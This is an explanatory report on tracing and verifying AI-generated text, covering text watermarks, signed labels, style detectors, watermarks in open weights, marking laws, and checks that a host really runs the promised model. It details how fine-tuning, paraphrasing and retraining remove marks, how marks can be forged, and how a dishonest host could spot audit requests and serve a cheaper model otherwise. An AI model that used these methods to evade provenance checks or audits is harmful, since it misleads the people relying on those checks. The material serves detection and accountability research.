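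*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions and found them doubtful. After hundreds of small changes, every text still showed traces of its origin, and the best automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases, or 10% once people had checked that the text was still good. These results are evidence that the proof poorly predicts what attackers will achieve by making many small changes. They give little reassurance about ordinary paraphrasing, which takes one step and, on WaterPark's figures, usually succeeds.

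Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes the mark, but says it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. This is reasonable if the concern is who chose the words, but the tenant wants to know whether a person worked out the advice, and a paraphrase can preserve every claim in it. The proof also concerns people who try to erase a mark. Most users, like the letting agent, do not try, so even a mark that only careless or indifferent people leave in place can identify a great deal of text.

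### Signed labels, stored outputs and writing style

Hosts attach signed labels to files under the C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) standard. The label, stored in the file's metadata, states which tool made or edited the file and carries a digital signature that reveals later tampering. Anyone can check it without a secret key, and a false match is very unlikely unless someone steals a signing key or a signer lies. Claude attaches these labels to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images, but text pasted into an email has no file metadata to hold one.

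The labels are also easy to lose. OpenAI says that uploading an image, changing its format, resizing it or taking a screenshot can remove them, so it also adds a SynthID mark to the pixels of its images. The mark is more likely to survive a screenshot but can hold less detail than the label. Platforms often don't pass the information on. When *The Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI video to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any indication of where it came from.

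Output matching requires no watermark, because the host stores everything its model writes and searches the store for text that resembles the one in question. The search can compare meaning instead of exact words, so it handles paraphrased text much better than a watermark does. Krishna and colleagues tried it in 2023 with a store of 15 million outputs and found 80% to 97% of paraphrased texts, at a false positive rate of 1%. A popular host would need a far larger store, in which chance resemblances would be more common, and the test is too old to show how matching performs on the outputs of 2026. The main obstacle is privacy, as Dathathri and colleagues note, since the host must store every conversation. A host that deletes chats after 30 days can't match older outputs, and a host that offers zero retention can't match text generated for the customers who use it.

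Style detectors need no cooperation from the host. Companies such as Pangram train classifiers on human and machine text to tell the two apart by their phrasing. Early results were poor, and OpenAI shelved its own classifier in 2023, according to Information Age. Dathathri and colleagues also warn of higher false positive rates for some groups, such as non-native speakers. Newer products are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one across several genres and text lengths. Pangram had close to zero false positives and misses, and was the only detector to keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much machine text.

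If the tenant only wants to know whether a machine wrote the email, a good style detector may well be more useful than a watermark. It works on text from hosts that apply no watermark, and the tenant can buy access to it. However, its error rates come from past tests and can change whenever a new model writes differently. The error rate for a green list can be calculated from the lists, whatever model produced the text. A style detector also gives much weaker evidence than a watermark does about which company's model was involved.

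### Forged marks

Researchers use the term spoofing for making a mark appear where it does not belong, for instance to make a company's model seem to have written a threat. Spoofing can be very easy, because a mark that survives editing also survives malicious editing. Suppose a marked reply of 200 tokens contains 160 green ones and states that the landlord must return the deposit. If the landlord inserts the word "not", $z$ falls from 8.5 to about 8.3 at worst, so the detector still finds the host's mark on advice that the model never gave.

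More ambitious forgers try to imitate a watermark without the key. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a basic security problem for hosted models. Watermarks can also spread without intent to deceive. Fernandez shows that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text can carry detectable traces of the watermark, so a positive result may come from a model that only learned from the host's outputs.

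A digital signature would expose the inserted "not", but anyone can delete a signature. Puccetti finds this trade-off throughout the field, where marks that survive editing can be forged and labels that resist forgery are easy to remove. Using both does not fully solve the problem, because a forger can remove the signed label and alter the text while leaving the watermark in place, so the result still appears to come from the model.

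### Reading a result

A strong watermark score almost rules out coincidence if the text is long enough and the detector handles repetition properly. Claude may have drafted the text, translated it or revised it heavily, and Anthropic says the mark cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. Proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own words to be detected, though Anthropic warns that it sometimes leaves enough. Someone may also have changed the text since. A detected mark is therefore good evidence that a particular host's model processed some version of the text, but weak evidence about who is responsible for its current content.

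Courts may ask for more than that. Tamim and Khan compared their three methods with the five *Daubert* factors, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence, and none satisfied more than two. They object mainly that error rates vary so much with the model and settings that an expert witness could not state one for the text in question. Their sample was small and their judgement concerns particular configurations, but WaterPark's results give the same reason for caution.

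Even if a machine wrote the email, the detector may find no mark because the email is too short, too factual or too heavily edited, or because it came from an older model, a host that doesn't mark its outputs or an open model run without a watermark. Suppose the tenant thinks it equally likely that a person or a machine wrote the email, that 60% of machine-written emails start with a mark, and that the detector finds half of those marks after ordinary rewriting. A negative result then lowers the chance that a machine wrote it only from 50% to 41%.

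## Watermarks built into published weights, and the marking laws

The letting agent could avoid Claude's watermark by downloading an open model and running it on her laptop. Hosts add their text watermarks in the sampler, and someone who holds the weights can sample without adding one. In the earlier example, the green list raised the probability of *money* at that point in the text from 24% to 71%. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that a watermark on an open model has to be in the weights themselves, so that ordinary sampling picks *money* there 71% of the time.

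Everyone who downloads the model gets the same file, so a watermark built into the weights can show at best that a text came from that model or one derived from it, and can't identify the user. Forgery also matters less than it does for a company that hosts its model, because anyone can have the downloaded model write a threat that carries a genuine watermark.

### Editing the weights or training them

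One way to place the mark is to change the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into one logit per token. A 2024 scheme called Unremovable adds a secret random number to each token's logit. Each token's number stays the same at every step, so the model is slightly more likely to choose certain tokens throughout its output. The scheme stores these numbers in a bias, an optional list of constants. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that no prominent open model has a bias in that layer, so a user who notices it can switch it off.

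GaussMark, from 2025, adds small random noise to a model's existing weights. Its detector uses that noise to calculate whether moving the weights further in the same direction would make a text more probable, which is usually the case for marked text.

The alternative is to train the model to imitate a watermarked one. The developer uses the original model with a green-list sampler as the teacher, and trains a student until its probabilities match the teacher's watermarked ones. The student then favours green tokens without the green-list sampler, so the ordinary green-list detector works on its text.

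Imitation has limits because the student has to learn an arbitrary rule. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues) trained Llama-3-8B to imitate a weak green-list watermark whose list depended on one preceding token. The detector's AUC was 0.99 on the teacher's text but only 0.84 on the student's. When the list depended on two preceding tokens, the AUC fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing, even with a stronger mark.

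### What survives a user's changes

People who download open models often change them, usually without thinking about watermarks. To show how common it is to share edited versions, Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads. They ran the first systematic test of what they call durability, a watermark's ability to survive such changes.

They marked Llama-2-7B in several ways, modified each marked model and had it continue 100 news articles for 200 tokens. The table gives the share of these texts that the detectors flagged at a false positive rate of 5%. Pruning means setting some weights to zero to save memory, and merging means blending the weights of two models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small addition to the weights instead of all of them.

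| Change to the marked model | Green list, by imitation | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% | 98–99% |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% | Not tested |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% | 93% |
| 500 steps of LoRA on web text | 76% | 86% | 94% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% | 24% |
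| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% | 23% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on maths | 55% | 66% | 51% |

Quantization and pruning did little harm because both are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Fine-tuning on general text did the most damage, since the model was learning from unmarked text of the same kind the researchers then tested it on. An imitation of another watermark, which changes only the source of the random numbers, started at 81% and fell to 9% after 500 steps.

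Watermarks probably survive merging better in ordinary use than the merging results suggest. Users normally merge models from the same family, and if the developer marked the first model, every model derived from it carries the mark too. An equal merge with the unmarked original is possible only if the original is available, and then a user who dislikes the mark has no reason to merge.

Longer imitation training helps the watermark survive fine-tuning somewhat better. In a small experiment with GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues increased this training from about 40 million tokens to about 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate was 63%, compared with 47% for the shorter training. Nobody knows whether that gain carries over to a large model, where such training would be expensive.

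### OpenStamp and OpenMark

Two newer methods try to make the mark harder to lose. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, edit the output layer but avoid the telltale bias. If $h$ is the model's internal state after reading the text so far and $U$ is the original output layer, the published model calculates

$$\text{logits} = (U + \Delta W)\,h, \qquad \Delta W = G\,S\,P.$$

The matrix $P$ maps the internal state to a space where passages with similar meanings lie close together. $S$ uses the position in that space to choose one of a fixed set of green lists, and $G$ raises the logits of the tokens on that list. A paraphrase tends to get the same list as the original because their meanings are similar. The developer publishes only the sum $U + \Delta W$, so a user sees an output layer of the usual shape.

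The detector compares how probable the text is under the marked model and under the original:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t)}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and both probabilities are conditional on the preceding text. If the mark raises the probability of *money* from 24% to 71% and the model picks it, that token adds about 1.06 to the sum. If the model picks *deposit*, whose probability the mark has lowered from 67% to 26%, the token subtracts about 0.94. Tokens that add to the sum are more common in marked text.

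On unmodified models, the detector found at least 99% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. After another model paraphrased the texts, the detector still found 91% of those from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, it found 100% of marked news texts but only 70% of marked replies to instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues had also noticed that a mark fades fastest on the kind of text used for fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned to write tenancy letters would therefore lose the mark in those letters first.

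A determined user might try to remove the watermark by discarding the output layer and training a new one. Bakshi and colleagues tested this using perplexity, which is lower when a reference model assigns the text higher probability. The watermarked model scored 15.1, while the model with a new output layer still scored 352 after training on 800 million tokens, so for most people removing the watermark this way would not be worth the compute. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on web text is a better attack because it gradually weakens the watermark without ruining the model. Their longest LoRA run took 2,500 steps and used about 60 million tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that would take one data-centre GPU a few hours.

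The method also requires the developer to keep the original weights secret, since anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other and recover $\Delta W$. Bakshi and colleagues say it therefore doesn't apply to models whose original weights are already public. This rules out every open model released so far without a mark, and those models will remain available.

OpenMark, the method in *OpenMarkX*, builds on the finding that students learn arbitrary green lists badly. It trains a small network together with the language model to choose which tokens to favour based on the preceding ten words. The rule can then shift towards one that is easier for the model to learn, and the detector tests for the learned rule. To make the mark last, Xue and colleagues looked for the kind of fine-tuning that erases it, and found that text full of unfavoured tokens caused most of the erasure. During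 training, they therefore calculate how such text would change the weights, and penalise the model if a small step in that direction weakens the mark.

The detector found 92% of texts from the unmodified Llama-3-8B model at a 1% false positive rate. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths problems, it found 70% at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 48% for the best older method. After 1,500 steps, the figures were 37% and 23%. For models fine-tuned on code, the advantage was smaller, at 71% compared with 65% after 300 steps. Users can still remove most of the watermark by fine-tuning the model for a task, even if they don't know the watermark is there.

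### What such a detection is worth

A platform that scans posts automatically needs a low false alarm rate. Suppose it scans a million posts, of which 10,000 come from a fine-tuned copy of a model marked with OpenMark.

| Fine-tuning steps | False positive rate | Marked posts found | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 7,000 | 12% |
| 300 | 1% | 4,300 | 30% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 3,700 | 7% |
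| 1,500 | 1% | 1,700 | 15% |

A platform could not delete posts or suspend accounts on this evidence, but it could use the flags to decide which accounts to examine more closely, where the weak test is more useful. If an account has posted 50 long comments, chance alone should produce two or three flags at the 5% rate, while a model with 1,500 steps of fine-tuning should produce about 18. If the errors are independent, chance would produce 18 or more flags less than once in a billion times. They may not be independent, because a person's habits of phrasing recur across their comments.

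A court usually starts with other evidence. If that evidence puts the chance that a particular fine-tuned model wrote a disputed letter at 50%, a watermark flag at the 5% threshold raises it to 93% for a model fine-tuned for 300 steps, or 88% for one fine-tuned for 1,500. Either figure might support a civil claim but is far from proof beyond reasonable doubt. To state either one, an expert witness would have to know how the user had modified the model, and often only the user knows that. The absence of a flag lowers the chance only to 40% for a model fine-tuned for 1,500 steps.

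The false positive rate is less certain than for a hosted green list, where it follows from how the host draws the lists. Xue and colleagues set their threshold on human-written web text, then measured false positive rates between 0.8% and 1.3% on other human and machine text, close to the intended 1%. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their score is not a formal statistical test, because its typical value on unmarked text varies with the source. A threshold that works for news articles may therefore be wrong for letters from landlords.

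### Fingerprints and training traces

A developer who sends a model to a limited group of customers may care more about identifying a customer who leaks it than about tracking its outputs. The developer can give each customer a slightly different copy with its own fingerprint, a secret question that only that copy answers in a particular way.

*CLMTracing* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that write code. The secret question is a string of random capitals, digits, small letters, punctuation and spaces, in that order, followed by a fixed instruction. The answer is a meaningless word assigned to one customer. The method trains the model on ten such questions, and also on random strings that break the pattern and should get a normal reply, so that a thief who types gibberish won't set off the fingerprint by accident. This training changes only a small share of the weights.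 In one test with StarCoder2-7B, 90% of the fingerprint survived fine-tuning, while a version without the durability measures lost all of it.

Fingerprints can survive better than watermarks because a single correct answer to any of the ten questions is enough to identify the copy, while a watermark has to influence hundreds of ordinary word choices. But the investigator must be able to question the suspected model, which is possible if the thief sells access to it online but not if he runs it in private. A fingerprint would not help the tenant, because she has only an email.

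A watermark unique to each copy identifies the copy's first recipient, who may have lost the file to a hacker. If anyone can download a model anonymously, there is no recipient to record. A site could give each registered user a different copy, but two users who compared their files would find the weights that differ.

Watermarked text leaves traces in a model trained on it, and these provide a third kind of evidence without anyone having to plant them on purpose. Sander and Fernandez call this effect radioactivity, and Fernandez devotes a chapter of his thesis to it. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), they and their colleagues could detect it when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with a probability below one in 100,000 that the result was a coincidence. They assumed access to the suspected model's weights, so open release makes this check easier. The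 check would help a host show that a competitor had trained on its outputs, but the trace is usually much too faint to identify a single email.

### Where the marking laws place the duty

Three sets of rules now require marks on AI-generated content, and each regulates mainly the companies that offer a finished product.

| Rules | Who must mark | Which content | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative systems | Text, images, audio, video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
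| California's SB 942, amended by AB 853 | Makers of public generative systems with over a million monthly users | Images, audio, video | 2 August 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Companies that offer generative services to the public | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | 1 September 2025 |

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires outputs to be marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificial. Ordinary editing aids and some police systems are exempt. The 2026 Omnibus gave older systems four extra months to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

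The Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but Article 2(12) keeps Article 50 in force for them. William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* describes them as fully subject to it. The marking duty applies to AI systems, however, and a file of weights is a model, a distinction that Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* also makes. A company that builds a chatbot on an open model must mark the chatbot's output, while a developer who publishes only the weights generally need not. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidance merely encourages developers to add marks at the model level.

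Fine-tuning a model can make a company responsible for marking its outputs. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that a company that modifies an existing generative system, for example by training it on new data, and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. The company can't excuse missing marks by saying its fine-tuning erased them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

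The letting agent would probably have no marking duty. If she runs a downloaded chat program, its publisher may well count as a provider and have to build in a mark, but she can switch to a program without one. As a professional user, she would have to disclose deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest, but a private email about a deposit is neither.

A voluntary code of practice, final since 10 June 2026, sets out how providers can meet Article 50(2). The European Commission and the AI Board have judged it adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Under the code, providers should generally use two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark, and offer a way to check for them, as Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final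 Code Of Practice* (2026) reports. National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* explains that a single layer is enough for text that can't carry metadata.

The first draft of the code went further on open models. It suggested that developers encode marks in the weights during training to help companies that build on the models, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. A second draft in March 2026 eased model developers' obligations, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers*. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that developers not bound by Article 50 may still sign the final code.

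California's SB 942 deals with published weights more directly. It requires large providers to place a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video, and to offer a free tool for detecting it. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. This works for a business customer with a signed contract, but it is hard to apply to a licence such as Apache 2.0, which is common among open models. Apache 2.0 lets users modify the software freely and is irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms. Even where a developer can revoke a licence, the user still has a copy of the weights.

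AB 853, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, also restricts sites that offer model weights or source code for download. From 1 January 2027, they may not knowingly make available a generative system that fails to place the required disclosures. From the same date, large social networks, search engines and similar platforms must show users the provenance data they find in files. These rules do not apply to text-only models, because the disclosures cover only images, audio and video.

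China's measures require visible labels on much generated content and hidden labels in file metadata, and they encourage watermarks. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell viewers what they find. A service may omit the visible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but it must keep a record of the request for at least six months. These duties apply to online services, not to someone who only publishes weights. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove labels or supply tools for doing so. An authority could perhaps apply that ban to a model modified to produce unlabelled content, although private use of such a model would be very hard to discover.

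### What the laws ask and what the methods can do

Article 50(2) requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as this is technically feasible. Paul Weiss reports that the Commission has found no single technique that meets the standard. Marks on text from an open model fall far short of it, because metadata added as a second layer is lost as soon as someone copies the text, and even the best mark in the weights can't be detected in most of the output after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning. The feasibility clause means that a provider does not break the law merely because its mark can be removed. Providers may find it harder to justify publishing a new system with no mark in its weights, now that OpenStamp and OpenMark offer one with little loss of quality.

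California requires the hidden disclosure to give, where feasible and reasonable, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. A mark in the weights is the same in every output, so it could identify the provider and version but not the time or the individual image. For example, Stable Signature, a method in Fernandez's thesis, retrains the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels so that every image carries the same signature. Anything that changes from image to image has to come from the program around the model, which the user of an open model controls.

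The signature can also be removed. In *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), Hu and colleagues did this by fine-tuning the same part of the generator, with little loss of image quality. SB 942 requires disclosures to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible.

A hosting site's obligations under AB 853 will depend largely on the word "knowingly". A site can read model descriptions and take down models that advertise watermark removal. To find out whether ordinary fine-tuned copies still watermark their images, it would have to run every new upload and test the images with the original developer's detector.

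## Checking a reply by computing it again

In 2025, several companies hosted Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They offered the same published weights, but quality varied between them. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version on rough statistics of how the model called tools. A company that hosts its own model can also miss a fault. That year, Anthropic went weeks without noticing a bug that stopped Claude's sampler from picking the most likely tokens.

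The obvious way to detect such faults is to rerun the same model on the same input and compare the results. This isn't easy, because even an honest host often produces different text from the verifier.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

The main cause is rounding, which depends on the order of addition. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a common 16-bit format. Adding from left to right gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first should give −65,503, but the format can't hold that number, so the computer rounds it to −65,504 and the total is 0. The result also depends on the type of chip. Multiplying the same two short lists of numbers gave 0 on Nvidia's L40S GPU and 0.0020 on its A100.

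Mixture-of-experts models add another complication on a busy server. These models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and an expert may take only a limited number of tokens. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the experts that handle a customer's token can therefore depend on other customers' requests in the same batch.

These differences appear even without random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same input 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies (cited by Karvonen and colleagues). A verifier who required identical text would therefore often accuse an honest host.

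Hosts can use programs that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Cankaya (2026) says in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that an earlier version reduced a server's throughput by about 20%, and that DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the programs behind its V4 models. But these programs give identical results only when the chip type and software are also the same. A verifier who wants to compare hosts with different equipment needs a test that tolerates small numerical differences.

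### Comparing many replies

One approach is to compare a large number of the host's replies with replies from a trusted copy. Model Equality Testing, a 2025 method by Gao and colleagues that Karvonen and colleagues summarise, measures how similar the two collections are. If $k(x,y)$ is the similarity of two replies, compared position by position, the method estimates

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

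Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the host, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. If the host runs the same model as the trusted copy, a host's reply resembles a trusted reply as much as two trusted replies resemble each other, and the terms cancel. The test needs only text, so it also works on a closed model if the customer has saved earlier replies. In that case, the test could show that the model had changed, but not that the first version was the one the company advertised.

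In a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, the verifier gets one reply to each question from the host and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. The verifier then ranks the host's reply among them by the probabilities that the copy assigns. If the host's model matches the copy, every rank is equally likely. The test needs a lot of generated text, and it could not reliably distinguish a model quantized to 8 bits from the original.

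Cross-entropy is a statistic that takes less computation. The verifier averages $-\log p$ over the tokens in a reply, where $p$ is the probability that the trusted copy gives each token. In the earlier example, *deposit* has a probability of 67% and adds 0.41, while *money*, at 24%, adds 1.41. A quantized model picks unlikely tokens slightly more often, which raises the average, but the host can bring it down by lowering the temperature. When Karvonen and colleagues did this with a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, the cross-entropy test did little better than guessing.

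Statistical tests can miss such tricks because a model could plausibly have written many different replies. For example, *deposit* is an ordinary next word after "The landlord must return the", whether or not the sampler picked it.

### Replaying the random draws

A verifier who also knows the sampling seed can be much stricter, because only one token is then correct at nearly every position. Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, relies on this. The verifier feeds the question and the host's whole reply into the model and gets the logits for every position in a single pass, each based on the host's preceding tokens. It does this instead of generating a new reply because the two texts would diverge after one different token. The single pass is also 3 to 5 times faster than generating the reply, because the chip can process all the tokens in parallel.

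At each position, the verifier uses the seed to recreate the random draws and adds them to its own logits. It then calculates how far the token that the host claims to have picked falls short of the best one:

$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_c + T g_c).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $g_i$ is its random draw, $T$ is the temperature and $c$ is the claimed token. In the earlier example, the logits of *deposit*, *money* and *keys* were 2, 1 and 0, the draws were 0.1, 1.6 and −0.3, and the temperature was 1.

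| Token the host claims | Verifier's total | Gap $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| *money* | 2.6 | 0 |
| *deposit* | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| *keys* | −0.3 | 2.9 |

Suppose the host secretly uses a quantized model whose logits for these tokens are 2.4, 0.8 and 0. Its totals are 2.5, 2.4 and −0.3, so it picks *deposit*, and the verifier records a gap of 0.5. An honest host whose logits are off by a thousandth still picks *money*. Rounding can change an honest host's choice only when two totals are almost equal, and then the gap is tiny. Measuring the gap therefore works better than counting mismatched tokens.

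Many hosts discard unlikely tokens before the random draw. If the host claims a token that the verifier would have discarded, the gap is infinite, so the verifier caps every gap. It then averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from machines it trusts. Choosing the cap well sometimes reduced the number of tokens needed to less than a fifth.

### What the replay detects

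Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 2,000 chat prompts. Their honest setups used different types and numbers of GPUs and two different serving programs. In the faulty setups, they changed one thing at a time, such as the seed or the precision of the weights. They report about a million output tokens per configuration, though their tables list between 380,000 and 810,000.

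An honest host's tokens reportedly matched the verifier's more than 98% of the time. This holds for the two smaller models, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B the share fell to 97% on A100 GPUs and 95% with a serving program from Hugging Face. Cheating does not lower the share much, because most words in a reply are nearly certain to be chosen. With 4-bit quantization, 92–93% of tokens still matched, and with the wrong seed, 76–85% did.

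The next table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. It pools honest setups across several kinds of hardware. The figures are AUCs that count only thresholds with a false positive rate below 1%, and 0.5 still means guessing. The KV cache holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, and a host can store it at 8-bit precision to save memory.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
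|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KV cache in 8 bits | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The AUC of over 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens covers all thresholds. At strict thresholds alone, it is 0.98, so a cautious verifier should collect about 1,000 tokens, which is only a few replies.

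When host and verifier used the same equipment, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change. Cross-entropy also detected it in the pooled setting, because a higher temperature directly increases the share of unlikely tokens. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend running several tests side by side, which takes almost no extra computation once the verifier has the logits.

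Someone also has to decide which setups count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap with the Hugging Face program was 0.06, slightly more than the 4-bit model's 0.05, even though the program used the full-precision weights. Karvonen and colleagues left this setup out of their main pool because they considered its differences too large to accept as noise. The choice is defensible, but a host that honestly used this program would fail the test. A fair check therefore needs a list of acceptable software agreed in advance.

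They also simulated a fault that made the sampler ignore the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and pick at random between the two most likely options. Averaging the gaps did not reveal the fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but looking only at the largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A verifier checking for rare bugs should therefore look at the largest gaps as well as the average.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

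Comparing tokens ignores most of what the model computed. A host can instead send a compact summary, or fingerprint, of the model's internal numbers along with the reply. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer. The verifier runs the reply through its own copy of the model and checks that the values agree. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC uses a single threshold for all models and so fails to detect small changes such as quantization.

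Their own version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the whole internal state, typically at least 4,096 numbers, with a random matrix $P$. The host computes $Pa$ from its state $a$, and the verifier computes $P\hat{a}$ from its own state $\hat{a}$ with the same matrix. The test score is the distance between them:

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert.$$

Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a short fingerprint of perhaps 8 or 32 numbers is enough. The method needs no seed and far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR. With two tokens, it detected 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999, or 0.985 at strict thresholds. To detect an 8-bit KV cache with near certainty, the host needed to send less than half a byte per token when both sides used the same GPUs, and 30 bytes per token when they used different ones. TOPLOC needed about twice as much in both cases.

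Like any check on a model's internal numbers, a fingerprint does not show that the host sampled the text honestly. A host could write "The landlord may keep the deposit" by hand, run it through the promised model afterwards and pass. Activation-DiFR's results confirm this limit. With 16 tokens, it detected 4-bit quantization perfectly, but at strict thresholds it detected a wrong seed or a changed temperature no better than guessing would.

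A fingerprint is still useful against a host that only wants to save money, but it would not reveal a sampler fault like the one in Claude. Token-DiFR checks both the model's computation and the sampling, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend using the two methods together where the stakes are high.

### An audit of five public hosts

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used the method on five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each host 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 and collected about 500,000 tokens. The hosts didn't have to cooperate, because at temperature 0 there are no random draws to reproduce. The verifier only checks whether the host picked the token with the highest logit each time.

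Groq scored between the researchers' full-precision version and that version with an 8-bit KV cache, which fits the near-full precision Groq advertised. SiliconFlow advertised 8 bits and scored close to the researchers' 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore shows that a host runs something other than the reference, but not that its replies are worse.

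A dishonest host could also recognise an audit run at temperature 0. Few customers use that setting, so the host could serve the genuine model for those requests and a cheaper one the rest of the time. Checking ordinary replies requires the seed used to sample them.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya shows that most of the rounding that the tests above tolerate as noise is predictable. A GPU normally adds numbers in a fixed order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size. The order is random only when a program uses atomic additions, which let parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In Cankaya's tests, only certain programs for models with integer-quantized weights used atomic additions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a later version of the model that caused the trouble with hosts, was the only tested model whose standard setup gave varying results,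 and its 4-bit weights were the cause.

If a program uses no atomic additions, the verifier can reproduce the model's calculations exactly from five records:

1. the type of GPU
2. the exact weights, in the precision the host used
3. the way the host split the model across GPUs
4. the versions of all the software
5. the number of requests in the batch at each step

Only the last item varies from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as one whole number per step. In Cankaya's experiments, the content of the other requests in a batch never affected a reply, so the verifier does not need to see other customers' questions. Two GPUs of the same model also gave identical results, even in different data centres.

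The verifier doesn't need the same type of GPU as the host either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor, including every rounding step. For one part of one layer of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values for a 4,000-token text. A complete pass through the model also matched an A100 exactly on texts of 32 and 250 tokens. On the newer H100, 38% of the values in one operation differed for a 100-token text, because Nvidia's software had switched to a proprietary routine that the program does not imitate. Most leading models use a mixture-of-experts design, which the program does not yet handle, though Cankaya found no new kind of arithmetic in the one such model whose code he inspected.

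*Hawkeye* provides independent evidence that this kind of imitation works. Badash and colleagues worked out how Nvidia's chips add by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. In one test they added two large numbers that cancel and a tiny third one, then shrank the third until it vanished from the result, which showed how many digits the chip keeps. They found that chips of the A100's generation add products in two groups of eight, while those of the H100's generation add all sixteen at once. Their program then reproduced 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices without error. They have not yet built it into a full language model.

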